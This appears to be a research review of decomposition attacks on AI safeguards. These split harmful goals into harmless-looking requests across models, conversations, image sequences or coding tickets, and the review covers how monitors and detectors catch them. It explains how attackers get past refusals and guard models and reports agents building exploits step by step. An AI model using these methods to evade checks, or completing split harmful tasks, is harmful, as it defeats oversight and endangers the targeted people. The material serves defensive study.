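A customer wants a three-tier cake for an office party, with a verse in icing that insults his manager. The bakery's chat assistant gives reliable instructions for tiered cakes but refuses to write insults. The small model on his laptop will write any insult, but cakes made from its instructions collapse. He gets the cake instructions from the bakery's assistant and the verse from the laptop model.

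Research on this arrangement began with *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The attacker in that paper has access to several models. At each turn he reviews everything he has received, picks a model and sends it a prompt. He succeeds if an output passes a fixed test, such as being a working program of the kind he wants, before he runs out of turns. The extra models help him only if they are good at different things.

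Jones and colleagues drop Glukhov and colleagues' assumption that the operator would permit every fragment. The attacker can give a prohibited piece, such as the insulting verse, to his own model if that model can handle it. The operator of the stronger model never sees that piece, so the attacker can divide more tasks than he could under the earlier assumption.

Researchers have tested two ways of dividing a task between a weaker model and a stronger one. In the first, a person split the task into a hard but permitted part and an easy but prohibited part. In the second, used for tasks that people find difficult to split, the weaker model proposed harmless related tasks and used the stronger model's solutions as worked examples. If a layered cake recipe were prohibited, for example, a rival baker's model might collect the stronger model's recipes for three other layered cakes and work out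 the prohibited one from those.

### What the second model added

In their largest experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to obtain programs that did a specified job but contained a deliberate security flaw. They tested 300 combinations of job and flaw, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and had the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the safeguarded model in the table below, never succeeded alone.

| Weaker model | Alone, in one step | Alone, doing both parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
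|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Dividing the task did little or nothing for a model working alone, so the improvement came from the second model. The improvement varied widely. The two smaller Llama models made little use of the good code they received, while the largest gained about 40 percentage points. Mistral and Mixtral began at nearly the same level, but one gained 25 points and the other 6.

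Other tasks gave similar results. For explicit pictures of unusual scenes, two image models together succeeded in 30% of attempts, while neither succeeded in more than 2% alone. The researchers judged those pictures themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. For hacking scripts, where the weaker model divided the task, the best pair succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the weaker model alone.

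An attacker who can already do the whole job gains nothing from a second model, so Brown and colleagues count only the improvement. They define *uplift* on a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the stronger model's help and *r*_weak is the share that the weaker model completes alone. To measure it, they generated 4,800 multiple-choice questions and kept those that strong unrestricted models agreed on, safeguarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Fifty biology questions remained.

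GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the harmful questions correctly when asked directly. When a weak model divided the questions and combined the replies, the figure rose to 45.3%, and a better way of dividing them raised it to 50.6%. On harmless questions that the strong model would answer anyway, dividing them reduced accuracy. An attacker therefore has reason to divide a request only when the direct request fails.

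Brown and colleagues selected questions that weak models fail, so these figures don't measure how often consultation would help with harmful tasks in general. The format also gives the attacker a list containing the right answer, which someone trying to reconstruct instructions wouldn't have.

### Six hundred aims and eight answering models

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* gives the most detailed comparison of answering models. The researchers collected 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of twelve areas such as fraud, privacy and computer security. An open 14-billion-parameter model, altered to stop refusing requests, turned each aim into five neutrally worded questions. The model under test answered each question separately, in one to three sentences. The altered model then combined the five answers, with instructions to add nothing.

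Only the answering model changed between runs. The runs used three sizes of Qwen (a family of open models from Alibaba), three sizes of Google's Gemma, and two commercial models, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5.2. Each model answered 3,000 questions in isolation, and the paper proposes searching past requests as a defence in this situation.

Four language models acted as judges. For each aim, they compared two combined answers, with the contributing models' identities hidden, and chose the one that would give more practical help. A model won if at least three judges chose its answer. Larger models tended to win within both the Qwen and Gemma families. The judges also scored each combined answer separately from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more convincing and specific text.

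| Answering model | Refused outright | Refused in part | Did not refuse | Mean score of combined answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 94.8% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% | 0.960 |
| Gemma3 1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 94.6% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3 12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 85.6% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% | 0.945 |
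| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% | 0.980 |

The models refused only 3.2% of the 24,000 questions outright, which is unsurprising given how neutral the wording was. In both families, the larger models refused more often than the smallest one, but the judges still found the larger models' combined answers more useful.

DeepSeek-Chat refused outright most often and did worse in the direct comparisons than the two larger models in each family. The researchers attribute its weaker results to these refusals, which left the combining model with less material. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek-Chat did slightly better than the 8B Qwen on the separate scores.

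### Refusals that still help

GPT-5.2 was the model most likely to refuse in part, declining a request but still revealing useful details. For example, a theatre's chat assistant might decline to name next season's play but mention that the actors need fencing lessons and that one of them plays a ghost. A journalist collecting clues could then guess that the play is *Hamlet*.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* treats partial refusals as a serious weakness, because a model can recognise a risk and still supply usable pieces. This finding follows partly from the grading rule, which counted a reply as a partial refusal only if it contained something useful for the question. It is less clear how much these replies contributed to the combined answers, because GPT-5.2 also answered 79% of the questions without refusing, and the researchers didn't repeat the combination step with the partial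 refusals removed. Even so, an operator that counts every reply containing "I can't help with that" as a successful refusal will overestimate its protection.

### A bound on the gap in risk

The same paper argues mathematically that better answering models might carry more of this risk. The argument uses a hypothetical *reference model* that has unlimited data and capacity and answers permitted questions exactly as the training data implies. If the data contains the ingredients of a prohibited result scattered over many sources, the reference model's answers will sometimes combine into that result.

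Let *R*\* be the probability that *k* answers from the reference model produce something prohibited when someone combines them, and let *R* be the same probability for the real, deployed model. The *excess loss* Δ measures how far the real model's answers depart from the reference on average, and is zero when they match. If Δ is the same for every question, then

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ / 2).

The proof first shows that Δ equals the average divergence between the two models' answers, a standard measure of how easily someone could tell their outputs apart. For *k* independent answers, the divergences add up to *k*Δ. Combining the answers can't increase this total, because the combined text depends on the models only through those answers. By Pinsker's inequality, two sources with divergence *D* can differ in the probability of any event by at most √(*D*/2).

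With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the limit is √0.025, or about 0.16. If the reference model would produce a prohibited result in 40% of attempts, the real model would do so in 24% to 56% of them.

Under the bound, a model with less excess loss must stay closer to the reference, so its risk could be higher or lower than before. If the training data doesn't support the prohibited result, *R*\* is low and a better model must stay close to that low value. The bound therefore doesn't imply that risk rises as models grow. It applies to questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a planner that chooses each question after reading the previous answer.

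A small figure such as 0.01 is easy to misread, because Δ applies to a whole answer. An excess loss of 0.01 per token would add up to about 1 over an answer of 100 tokens. Five such answers give a limit of about 1.58, which is of no use to an operator because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Safety training also deliberately moves a model away from what its original training data would imply, so a model that refuses often may have a large excess loss however capable it is.

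To test whether models can recover a whole from scattered parts, the researchers broke the instructions in 100 WikiHow how-to articles into separate facts. They added the facts to the training data of several very small language models but left out the instructions. Wider models, which have more capacity in each layer, gave the missing instructions a higher probability. This supports the idea, at least for ordinary household advice and models with only three layers.

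### What the judges could not see

In the 600-aim experiment, nobody checked whether the combined answers would work. Convincing, specific text can still contain an error that ruins the result. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that a grading scheme based on technical keywords matched human experts' judgments on 75% of comparisons but detected only 10.5% of deliberately planted mistakes.

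The judges in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* also disagreed with one another. When they compared the 32B Qwen with GPT-5.2, at least three agreed on a winner for 81% of the aims, but all four agreed for only 20.5%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.07 for that comparison and about 0.43 at best for the others. The broad ordering by size within each model family appears in both the comparisons and the separate scores, so it is more trustworthy than any ranking of the strongest models.

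The separate scores are high enough to raise a further doubt. Even the smallest Qwen, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.845 out of 1, and each judge gave the maximum to at least two thirds of the answers. The judges may have been lenient, or the combining model, which was more than twenty times larger than the smallest Qwen, may have supplied much of the content itself despite its instructions. The paper reports no run in which the combining model attempted the aims alone, so the scores can't show how much consulting the other models helped.

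Even an accurate usefulness score would not measure harm, because someone would still have to obtain materials, carry out the plan and avoid being caught, none of which the experiment tested. The researchers call for expert review before anyone uses the scores to support claims about real capability.

### How much help a good planner needs

The printer's assistant could plan his tiles without knowing what the poster showed, but asking good questions about a recipe or a program usually takes some knowledge of the subject. Consultation helps most when the person asking knows enough to ask good questions but not enough to do the work alone. A person who has never baked wouldn't know what to ask about the bakery's best-known cake, while a pastry chef could ask excellent questions but could probably make the cake without help. The rival baker falls between them, able to taste burnt sugar in the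 icing and ask about it without knowing how to make it.

The experiments fit this picture reasonably well. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) calls the arrangement *capability laundering*. On exercises from the CyBench security collection that it had failed alone, one unrestricted planner solved 8 of 14 with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Claude Opus 4.8. A smaller planner solved 2 of 21 and 4 of 15, respectively. The smaller Llama models in the 2024 study had similar trouble using good code.

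Jones and colleagues expect this kind of misuse to become more effective as both the weaker and the stronger models improve. A weaker model that plans better can attempt harder tasks and make better use of the stronger model's answers. But once an unrestricted model can complete a particular task alone, using the stronger model no longer helps with that task, and no safeguard on the stronger model can prevent the misuse.

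## Images whose meaning appears only in sequence

In the cases described so far, a person or a model has to combine the fragments before they can do harm. When the fragments are pictures, a viewer may combine them just by looking at them.

Suppose the office prohibits pictures that accuse her of eating the shared biscuits. Someone could take a portrait of her and ask a picture service for one small change after another, until it shows her with her hand in the tin. The last picture is an accusation by itself, and the service can check it. They could also post the original portrait, in which she is smiling, with the caption "The biscuits were delicious." The picture and the caption are each harmless alone, but they arrive in the same post, so a checker can read them together. But a checker that examines the two photographs of the tin separately will find nothing prohibited in either.

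### One picture changed in steps

Many recent models can both read and produce pictures, so a user can create a picture and then edit it by conversation. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, measured whether this produces harmful pictures more often than a direct request does. They turned 781 descriptions of harmful pictures into several kinds of task: a direct request, a single edit of a harmless picture, a combination of two harmless pictures, and a chain of four requests in which the first creates a picture and the other three change it. The tasks share the same targets, so differences in the results come mainly from how the picture is requested. Three language models judged the outputs, and their scores closely matched those of three human raters on a sample.

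| System | Direct request | One edit | Two pictures combined | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | not tested | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | not tested | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

The percentages are rates of harmful results. Working in four steps raised the rate by about 5 points for GPT-5 and 10 points for Gemini 2.5, the two commercial systems. It lowered the rate for all eight open models that could do both tasks, including the last three in the table. The open models generally produced a picture whatever the request, so an attacker had little reason to avoid asking directly. Four steps also gave the model more chances to make mistakes in the picture. OmniGen2's 17.4% is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than GPT-5.

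Lee and colleagues also found that the models that generated the images would be unreliable for checking the finished picture. When they asked the models whether their outputs were harmful, most leading models' answers matched those of the outside judges only around 60% of the time.

Researchers have also described attacks that spread a request over an image system's memory of a conversation, or over the scenes of a video.

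### A picture and its caption

Researchers have studied harmful combinations of pictures and text, mostly in memes, for longer than they have studied harmful image sequences. In 2020, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, released 10,000 memes that Facebook's AI researchers had designed to defeat any program that looks at only the picture or only the text. In their mild example, the words "love the way you smell today" are friendly and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but the words become an insult when printed on the photograph.

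For each hateful meme, they tried to find a replacement picture that made it harmless and a replacement text that did the same. They called these replacements *benign confounders*. For example, replacing the skunk with a bunch of roses turns the same words into a compliment. A program that flags memes by their words alone will wrongly flag the version with roses, and one that goes by the picture alone will wrongly flag a skunk captioned with a remark about how skunks smell.

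Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would score 50%. A program that used only the text scored 59.2%, and the programs that used only the picture scored about 52%. The best program that used both scored 64.7%, while trained human annotators scored 84.7%. These programs are now very old. *Beyond Hate* (2026) re-examined the same memes and argued that a single label, hateful or not, is too coarse for real moderation.

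In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) built a successor with 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries, covering fifteen kinds of harm. Human annotators rated the picture alone, the text alone and the two together, each as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" means that the material touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, such as a history lesson about a war.

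Models classified about 90% of the pairs correctly when the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when the picture and the text were each safe and unsafe only in combination. Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so the weakest models did worse than chance on these pairs, presumably because two safe parts led them to answer "safe". The separate ratings show that in 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had rated both parts correctly.

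Palaskar and colleagues then told the models to assess the picture, the text and the combination in turn before answering. This helped some weaker models, raising GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8 to 54.4 out of 100, but the stronger models' scores hardly changed. The best model, Gemini 2.5, scored 65.3 with the ordinary instructions and 64.3 with the step-by-step ones, while human annotators scored 91. The tests included models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so newer models may do better.

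A high score on such a test can also be misleading. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) points out that if every picture in a collection always has the same label, a program can get a perfect score without using the text. To prevent this, the paper combines two pictures with two questions to make groups of four cases. For example, photographs of a full swimming pool and an empty one each appear with the questions "What colour are the tiles?" and "Shall I dive in?" Only the question about diving into the empty pool is unsafe. A program given only the pictures must score the empty pool the same for both questions, so it can't rank the unsafe case first in more than half of the groups. A program given only the questions has the same limit, because it must score the diving question the same for both pools.

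A simple classifier using a model's internal calculations ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of such groups. The model had apparently combined the scene and the request, which suggests that some failures come from how models use this information when they give a verdict. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses similar matched pairs to trace how a model reaches its verdict.

### Fifty-five stories and five image models

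Propagandists used series of pictures long before computers. An antisemitic children's book published in Nazi Germany in 1936, for example, makes its accusation through the contrast between two ordinary-looking illustrations. Leng and colleagues, researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, begin their August 2026 study with this book. Image services now let users keep the same characters and setting from one picture to the next, which is useful for comics but also makes such propaganda easy to produce. The study tested how readily these services would produce it.

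The researchers collected 4,151 public posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators agreed that 217 of the posts told a story in at least two parts that the reader had to connect to get the point. They then agreed that 64 of these targeted an identifiable group. The researchers removed nine that involved the sexual exploitation of children, which left 55 stories. Fifty expressed hatred of a social group, and five were harmful distortions of children's tales.

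The researchers rewrote each story by hand as two to five requests for pictures, each describing a scene that looked ordinary alone. They prepared every story in English and Chinese and in three styles, one photographic and two based on well-known cartoons, which gave 330 versions. Five image models attempted each version three times, for a total of 4,950 attempts. The researchers sent each series of requests in a single conversation. If a service refused a request, they resent it once, unchanged. An attempt failed if any picture was missing.

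The models completed 4,717 series. Two human experts judged whether each conveyed hatred and agreed in 95.2% of cases. A third expert settled the rest.

| Image model | Failed attempts | Hateful, of completed series | In English | In Chinese | Hateful, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 2.2% | 80.4% | 96.9% | 64.3% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 5.6% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% | 92% |
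| Gemini 3.1 Image | 4.5% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 94% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 66.1% | 79% |
| GPT Image 2 | 6.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 93% |

Leng and colleagues emphasize the share of completed series that were harmful, which exceeded 80% for every model and reached 99.0% for GPT Image 2. The last column, calculated from their figures, includes failed attempts in the total, so it is closer to an attack success rate. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Image was slightly more harmful than GPT Image 2. The services' safeguards stopped very little by either measure. Only 2% to 6% of attempts failed, and some of those failures were technical errors rather than refusals.

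The two lower scores come almost entirely from the Chinese results. Some stories depended on writing inside the picture, such as a sign or a speech bubble, and the two older models often drew characters that looked Chinese but meant nothing. The annotators then labelled the series harmless because it no longer made its point. In English, all five models scored between 96.9% and 99.0%, so the apparent rise in risk from older models to newer ones is mostly because the newer models write Chinese better.

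The experts labelled whole series rather than individual pictures, so the evidence that each picture was harmless on its own comes from how the researchers wrote the requests and how rarely the services refused them.

### Detectors that see every picture

A service could wait until the series is complete and check all the pictures together. To test how well this works, Leng and colleagues assembled 969 hateful series from the three newer models, using at most one for each combination of story, language, style and model. They also produced 990 harmless series with similar characters and settings. In the biscuit example, the harmless version would show the same woman beside the same tin, still full an hour later. A detector that responded only to the presence of a tin would flag both versions.

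Some detectors accept only one picture at a time, so the researchers stacked each series into a single tall image. They gave other detectors the pictures separately, in order, and tested two general models both ways.

| Detector | Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | One composite image | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | One composite image | 7.3% | 1.0% |
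| LlavaGuard | One composite image | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One composite image | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | One composite image | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Ordered images | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordered images | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ordered images | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ordered images | 67.5% | 0.2% |

Q16, LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service are made specifically to find unsafe material, but they did much worse than the best general-purpose model, which still missed about a third of the hateful series. Q16 and LlavaGuard were built to judge individual pictures, so a stacked comic strip is an unusual input for them, and their scores don't show that they fail at their normal job. Llama Guard 4 received the pictures in order and did hardly better than LlavaGuard, so stacking can't fully explain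 the low scores.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost the same recall whether the pictures were separate or stacked into one image, but it raised far fewer false alarms when they were separate. Stacking can shrink details and make small writing hard to read.

### Stopping a series before it is finished

Leng and colleagues' first defence is a monitor that sits between the user and the image model. Each time the user sends a request, the monitor checks it together with all the earlier requests, in order, before the image model draws the next image. The monitor passes the new request on unless it finds hateful intent, in which case it blocks the request and ends the conversation, leaving the series unfinished.

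The monitor was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model that had done best at judging the pictures. The researchers had considered using the image generator itself, Gemini 3.1 Image, but on 100 series it gave the right verdict only 68% of the time, partly because it often responded to the question by drawing or editing a picture.

The monitor caught 107 of 110 hateful sequences of requests (97.3% recall) and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones (1.82%). With so few harmless sequences, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

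A second test covered users who upload the first picture themselves, for example to keep a character's face the same. The monitor received that picture and all the later requests. It caught 92.6% of the 969 hateful series, missing about 72, and raised no false alarms on the 990 harmless ones.

If a filter blocks only the last picture in a sequence, the user keeps the earlier ones and may be able to get the missing one elsewhere. The block is more useful when the last picture carries more of the meaning, and in a story that builds to a punchline, that could be nearly all of it.

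### Judging the finished set

A social network that receives a finished comic strip does not have the requests used to make it. For this situation, Leng and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first describe the story in writing and then use that description to decide whether the story was hateful. In the biscuit example, the description might note that the woman appears in both pictures and that the tin is empty in the second, which puts the connection between the pictures into words before the model decides.

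With the composite image, this raised recall from 66.7% to 80.2% and cut the false-positive rate from 3.1% to 0.3%. With ordered images, recall rose from 67.5% to 76.6%, with no false positives. The composite had no advantage in recall when the model judged directly, so the reason it did better here is unclear. In the ordered version, the model described each picture in turn, which may have distracted it from the links between them, but the study doesn't test this.

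The researchers also trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 200 hateful and 200 harmless series. Each training example included a written explanation of the verdict, and the model learned to write an explanation before answering. Its recall rose from 25.9% to 78.9%, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 5.9%. Some of the test series retold stories from the training set. On the 25 stories that were not in the training set, recall was 76.7% and the false-positive rate was 7.1%, so most of the gain carried over to new stories.

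Recall alone is a poor guide to which system a busy platform would prefer to run. If 100 of 100,000 series were hateful, describing and judging the composite image would catch about 80 and wrongly flag about 300. The monitor that read requests would catch 97 and, at its measured rate of 1.82%, wrongly stop about 1,800. Both systems would probably raise fewer false alarms in practice, because ordinary comics look much less like hateful ones than the study's harmless series did.

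### Why the requests reveal more

The same language model caught 97.3% of hateful series when it read the requests and at most 80.2% when it judged the finished pictures. An image model works from written instructions, so the user has to put the important connections into words. He must ask for the second biscuit picture to show the same woman, later in the day, beside the same tin, now empty. A detector that has only the pictures must recognise the woman and the tin, notice that the biscuits have gone and infer that she took them, and it can fail at any of these steps. The requests may also specify a mood or facial expression that shows only faintly in the picture.

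The gain from describing the pictures first supports this explanation, because the descriptions turned pictures into words without adding any information. The test with an uploaded picture also supports it. Recall dropped from 97.3% to 92.6% when the monitor saw a picture instead of the wording of the first request. The two tests used different numbers of series, so part of the drop may have another cause.

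Safety systems may also be better at judging text than images. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) paired safe and unsafe pictures with different editing requests and found that four image-editing systems were systematically more sensitive to the wording than to the picture. The paper measured only whether each system allowed or refused the request, not how harmful the resulting pictures were.

The advantage of reading requests might shrink if users knew about it. The researchers wrote their sequences to make the image model produce a clear story, and nobody in the study tried to hide the story from the monitor. A user could upload more of the pictures instead of generating them, or make each one in a new conversation, and the monitor would have less to read. Monitors that accumulate evidence over a conversation face the same difficulty with text.

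### Stories outside the test

The 4,950 attempts and 1,959 test series come from a small number of ideas. Each of the 55 stories could appear in the hateful test set up to 18 times, once for each combination of language, style and image model. A detector that fails on one version of a story is likely to fail on many others, so the results are less certain than the number of series implies. Forty-three of the 55 stories express racism against Black people, East Asians or Jewish people, and all of them came from one forum in one fortnight, so a detector could do well by recognizing a few common stereotypes.

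Real users' sequences might also be very different from the study's, which have at most five pictures and proceed in order. Somebody making a comic may ask for dozens, go back to change earlier ones and mix in unrelated requests. The study also doesn't cover other harms a series might convey, such as false accusations against a named person or instructions given in pictures. Hatred of a group may be easier to recognise than these because detectors have been trained on so many examples of it. A false accusation like the one about the biscuits is harder to judge because the monitor would also need evidence of whether the colleague had eaten them.

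## Programs built from harmless-looking coding tasks

Software is one of the easiest artefacts to divide because programmers already build it in pieces. This is true even though a program's parts must fit together exactly for it to run, whereas a series of pictures only has to be viewed to take effect.

### Why software divides so easily

Many malicious programs need parts similar to those in ordinary software. A theatre's box office program, for example, has parts that read a list of seats, send emails and run a job every night, and a dentist's booking system needs similar ones. Thousands of honest programmers therefore make the same requests an attacker would make. Programmers also agree how the parts will connect before anyone writes them, so whoever plans a program can assign the parts to people who never see the plan.

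*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes how a persistent workspace, with editable files and code repositories, lets an AI agent continue its work over time. The components of a program can therefore be written in separate tasks and saved as files, without ever appearing together in one conversation.

The attacker can also test the program and ask for repairs. A broken program often fails immediately, while a mistake in written instructions, such as a recipe, may not show until someone follows them. Researchers benefit too, because they can run the finished program instead of asking a language model whether it looks convincing.

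### A malicious user and a malicious colleague

A user who wants a malicious program to use against someone else can ask a coding assistant to write it in parts, as some criminals already do. The assistant's operator may never see the whole program.

Software companies assign work in small written orders called tickets, and many now give those tickets to coding agents. An insider can write a series of tickets that each request a plausible improvement but together leave the company's product with a security flaw. The harmful artefact is the product itself, which still does its normal job.

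The same thing could happen in a theatre. The manager tells the staff to hang the spare keys behind the counter of the staff cloakroom, so that they can all find them. A month later he opens the cloakroom to the audience, and then he replaces the attendant with self-service. Each order has a sensible reason, and the keys are safe after the first two because the attendant is next to them. After the third, anyone in the audience can take the key to the stage door.

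Unlike the operator of a coding assistant, the insider's company can inspect the whole product before releasing it, because the insider's pieces come together in the company's own code repository.

### Conversations that build malware

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) studied users who want malicious programs. They had a language model write test material based on thirteen kinds of malicious software. This material included 3,601 conversations, each dividing one task into up to five requests.

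Each request has one of four labels: benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious. The label describes the conversation up to that point, so an ordinary request can get a worse label if earlier requests reveal a harmful purpose. A cumulative check should give the request the same label. Zhou and colleagues argue that an assistant should keep helping until the conversation becomes harmful, and then refuse.

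Zhou and colleagues tested models that date mostly from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower for divided requests than for single ones, and the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, was 54 points lower. Both types of request also included other tricks to get past safeguards, so the difference is only a rough measure of what division adds. The conversations also become more openly malicious as they go on, so they partly test gradual persuasion. The study measured refusals but did not test whether the programs worked.

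They also trained several open models on their examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's average refusal rate on the test requests rose from 49.0% to 79.8%. For one kind of malware left out of the training data, it rose from 38.0% to 71.0%. The model's average score on ordinary programming exercises fell only slightly, from 80.1% to 79.3%. But those exercises are short and self-contained, so they wouldn't show whether the model had begun refusing honest users whose longer projects need the same components.

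### Clearing the conversation between steps

Kothamasu and colleagues tested agents that keep no memory from one step to the next. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company with databases, a file store, a chat system and a code repository. Attacks on code and the components it depends on make up one of its eight categories and 5 of the 101 templates behind the tasks. The benchmark is still relevant to software because the fragments remain in files and databases after the conversation is gone.

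A language model divided the tasks into 1,522 steps, with three to nine steps per task. The three guard models labelled nearly all of the steps benign at three different randomness settings. One person then checked a random sample of 150 steps and agreed with 94.7% to 98.7% of the labels, depending on the guard model.

Each agent attempted every task twice, once as a single request and once in steps. The researchers then checked the simulated company for the changes a successful attack would have made, and counted an attack as complete only if they found all of them. About three quarters of these checks used fixed rules, and the rest relied partly on a language model.

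| Agent | Refused the single request | Completed the single request | Refused at least one step | Completed the task in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
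| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

Dividing the task removed most of the refusals for every agent. It also made each step easier, so the rise in completed attacks comes from both effects.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer attacks than smaller models from the same companies, but refusals were not the main reason. Opus 5 refused a step in 14.6% of tasks and failed without refusing in another 42.7%. Kothamasu and colleagues read some of the transcripts and attributed these failures to overthinking. An agent that fails for this reason may succeed after its next update, so the lower completion rates are weak evidence of better safeguards.

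In these tests, no agent completed the task after refusing a step. But the researchers sent each step as written, and a real attacker could reword a refused step or send it to another model.

For comparison, the researchers gave the undivided tasks to a small model altered to stop refusing requests. It did not refuse any of them, but it also failed to complete any. They did not test it on the separate steps, which are easier, so the results do not show how many of the attacks needed a capable, safeguarded agent.

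### Three tickets and a working exploit

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested the insider's method with 199 chains of three tickets for ten web applications, covering 31 classes of security weakness and five programming languages. A coding agent received each ticket in a new session. It could see the code from earlier tickets, but not the earlier conversations or later tickets.

For every chain, the researchers wrote a script that starts a fresh copy of the finished application, tries to exploit the flaw and reports whether it succeeded. They kept a chain only if the application was safe after the first and second tickets and vulnerable after the third. About half of the roughly 400 candidates passed this and the other tests. The researchers checked 100 successful exploits by hand, and all were genuine.

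Nine agents worked through the tickets, and four of them also received each chain as a single request. The success rates for the separate tickets leave out attempts that broke the application.

| Coding agent | Vulnerable applications | Success rate with three tickets | Success rate with one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 171 | 85.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 131 | 70.4% | not tested |
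| Kimi K2.6 | 136 | 70.1% | not tested |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 69.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 126 | 65.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 | 65.1% | not tested |
| GPT 5.4 | 123 | 61.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 117 | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 53.3% | 1.9% |

When the agents received the single request, the two Claude models refused 78% to 89% of the time, while the two GPT models more often wrote a safe version of what the request described. Separate tickets got past both defences, and the agents refused only twice in all the runs that used them.

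This comparison changes more than the number of requests. Steinberg and Gal describe the single request as an ordinary ticket that doesn't name the flaw, but in several of the refusals they quote, the agent objects to being asked for a security vulnerability. If the single requests made the purpose more obvious, some of the difference comes from that rather than from splitting the task into three.

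The percentages also apply only to chains that the researchers selected because they worked. They don't measure how often real tickets leave a product vulnerable, or how often human programmers would have made the same mistake with the same instructions. An agent that carries out all three tickets faithfully may well produce the flaw, because the plan itself contains it. In one class of chain, the exploit shows only that the application stores data it should have rejected, which does no harm until another part of the program trusts that data.

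### Agents that remember every ticket

The agents might have missed the flaw because each session began with no memory of the previous ones. To test this, Steinberg and Gal gave the agents all three tickets in one conversation. GPT 5.3's success rate fell by 22.6 points, Sonnet 4.6's by 15.4, Opus 4.6's by 10.4 and GPT 5.4's by 2.0. The rates for the Gemini and Kimi agents barely changed.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that full memory closes about half of the gap between separate tickets and a single request, but the effect appears smaller in their own figures. Full memory reduced GPT 5.3's 65.5-point gap by 22.6 points, or about a third, and closed between 4% and 26% of the gap for the other three agents with both measurements. Most of the agents still built most of the flaws when they had the full history.

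A coding agent with the full history has the information to check whether the tasks together produce a harmful program, but its job is to complete the ticket. A separate reviewer assigned to judge the change might do better.

### Reviewers who read the whole change

Many companies now use an AI model to review code changes before adding them to a product. Steinberg and Gal gave ten such reviewers the combined changes from all three tickets in each chain. The conditions for checking the whole were favourable, because the pieces were already together, nothing was disguised and the product had not yet been released.

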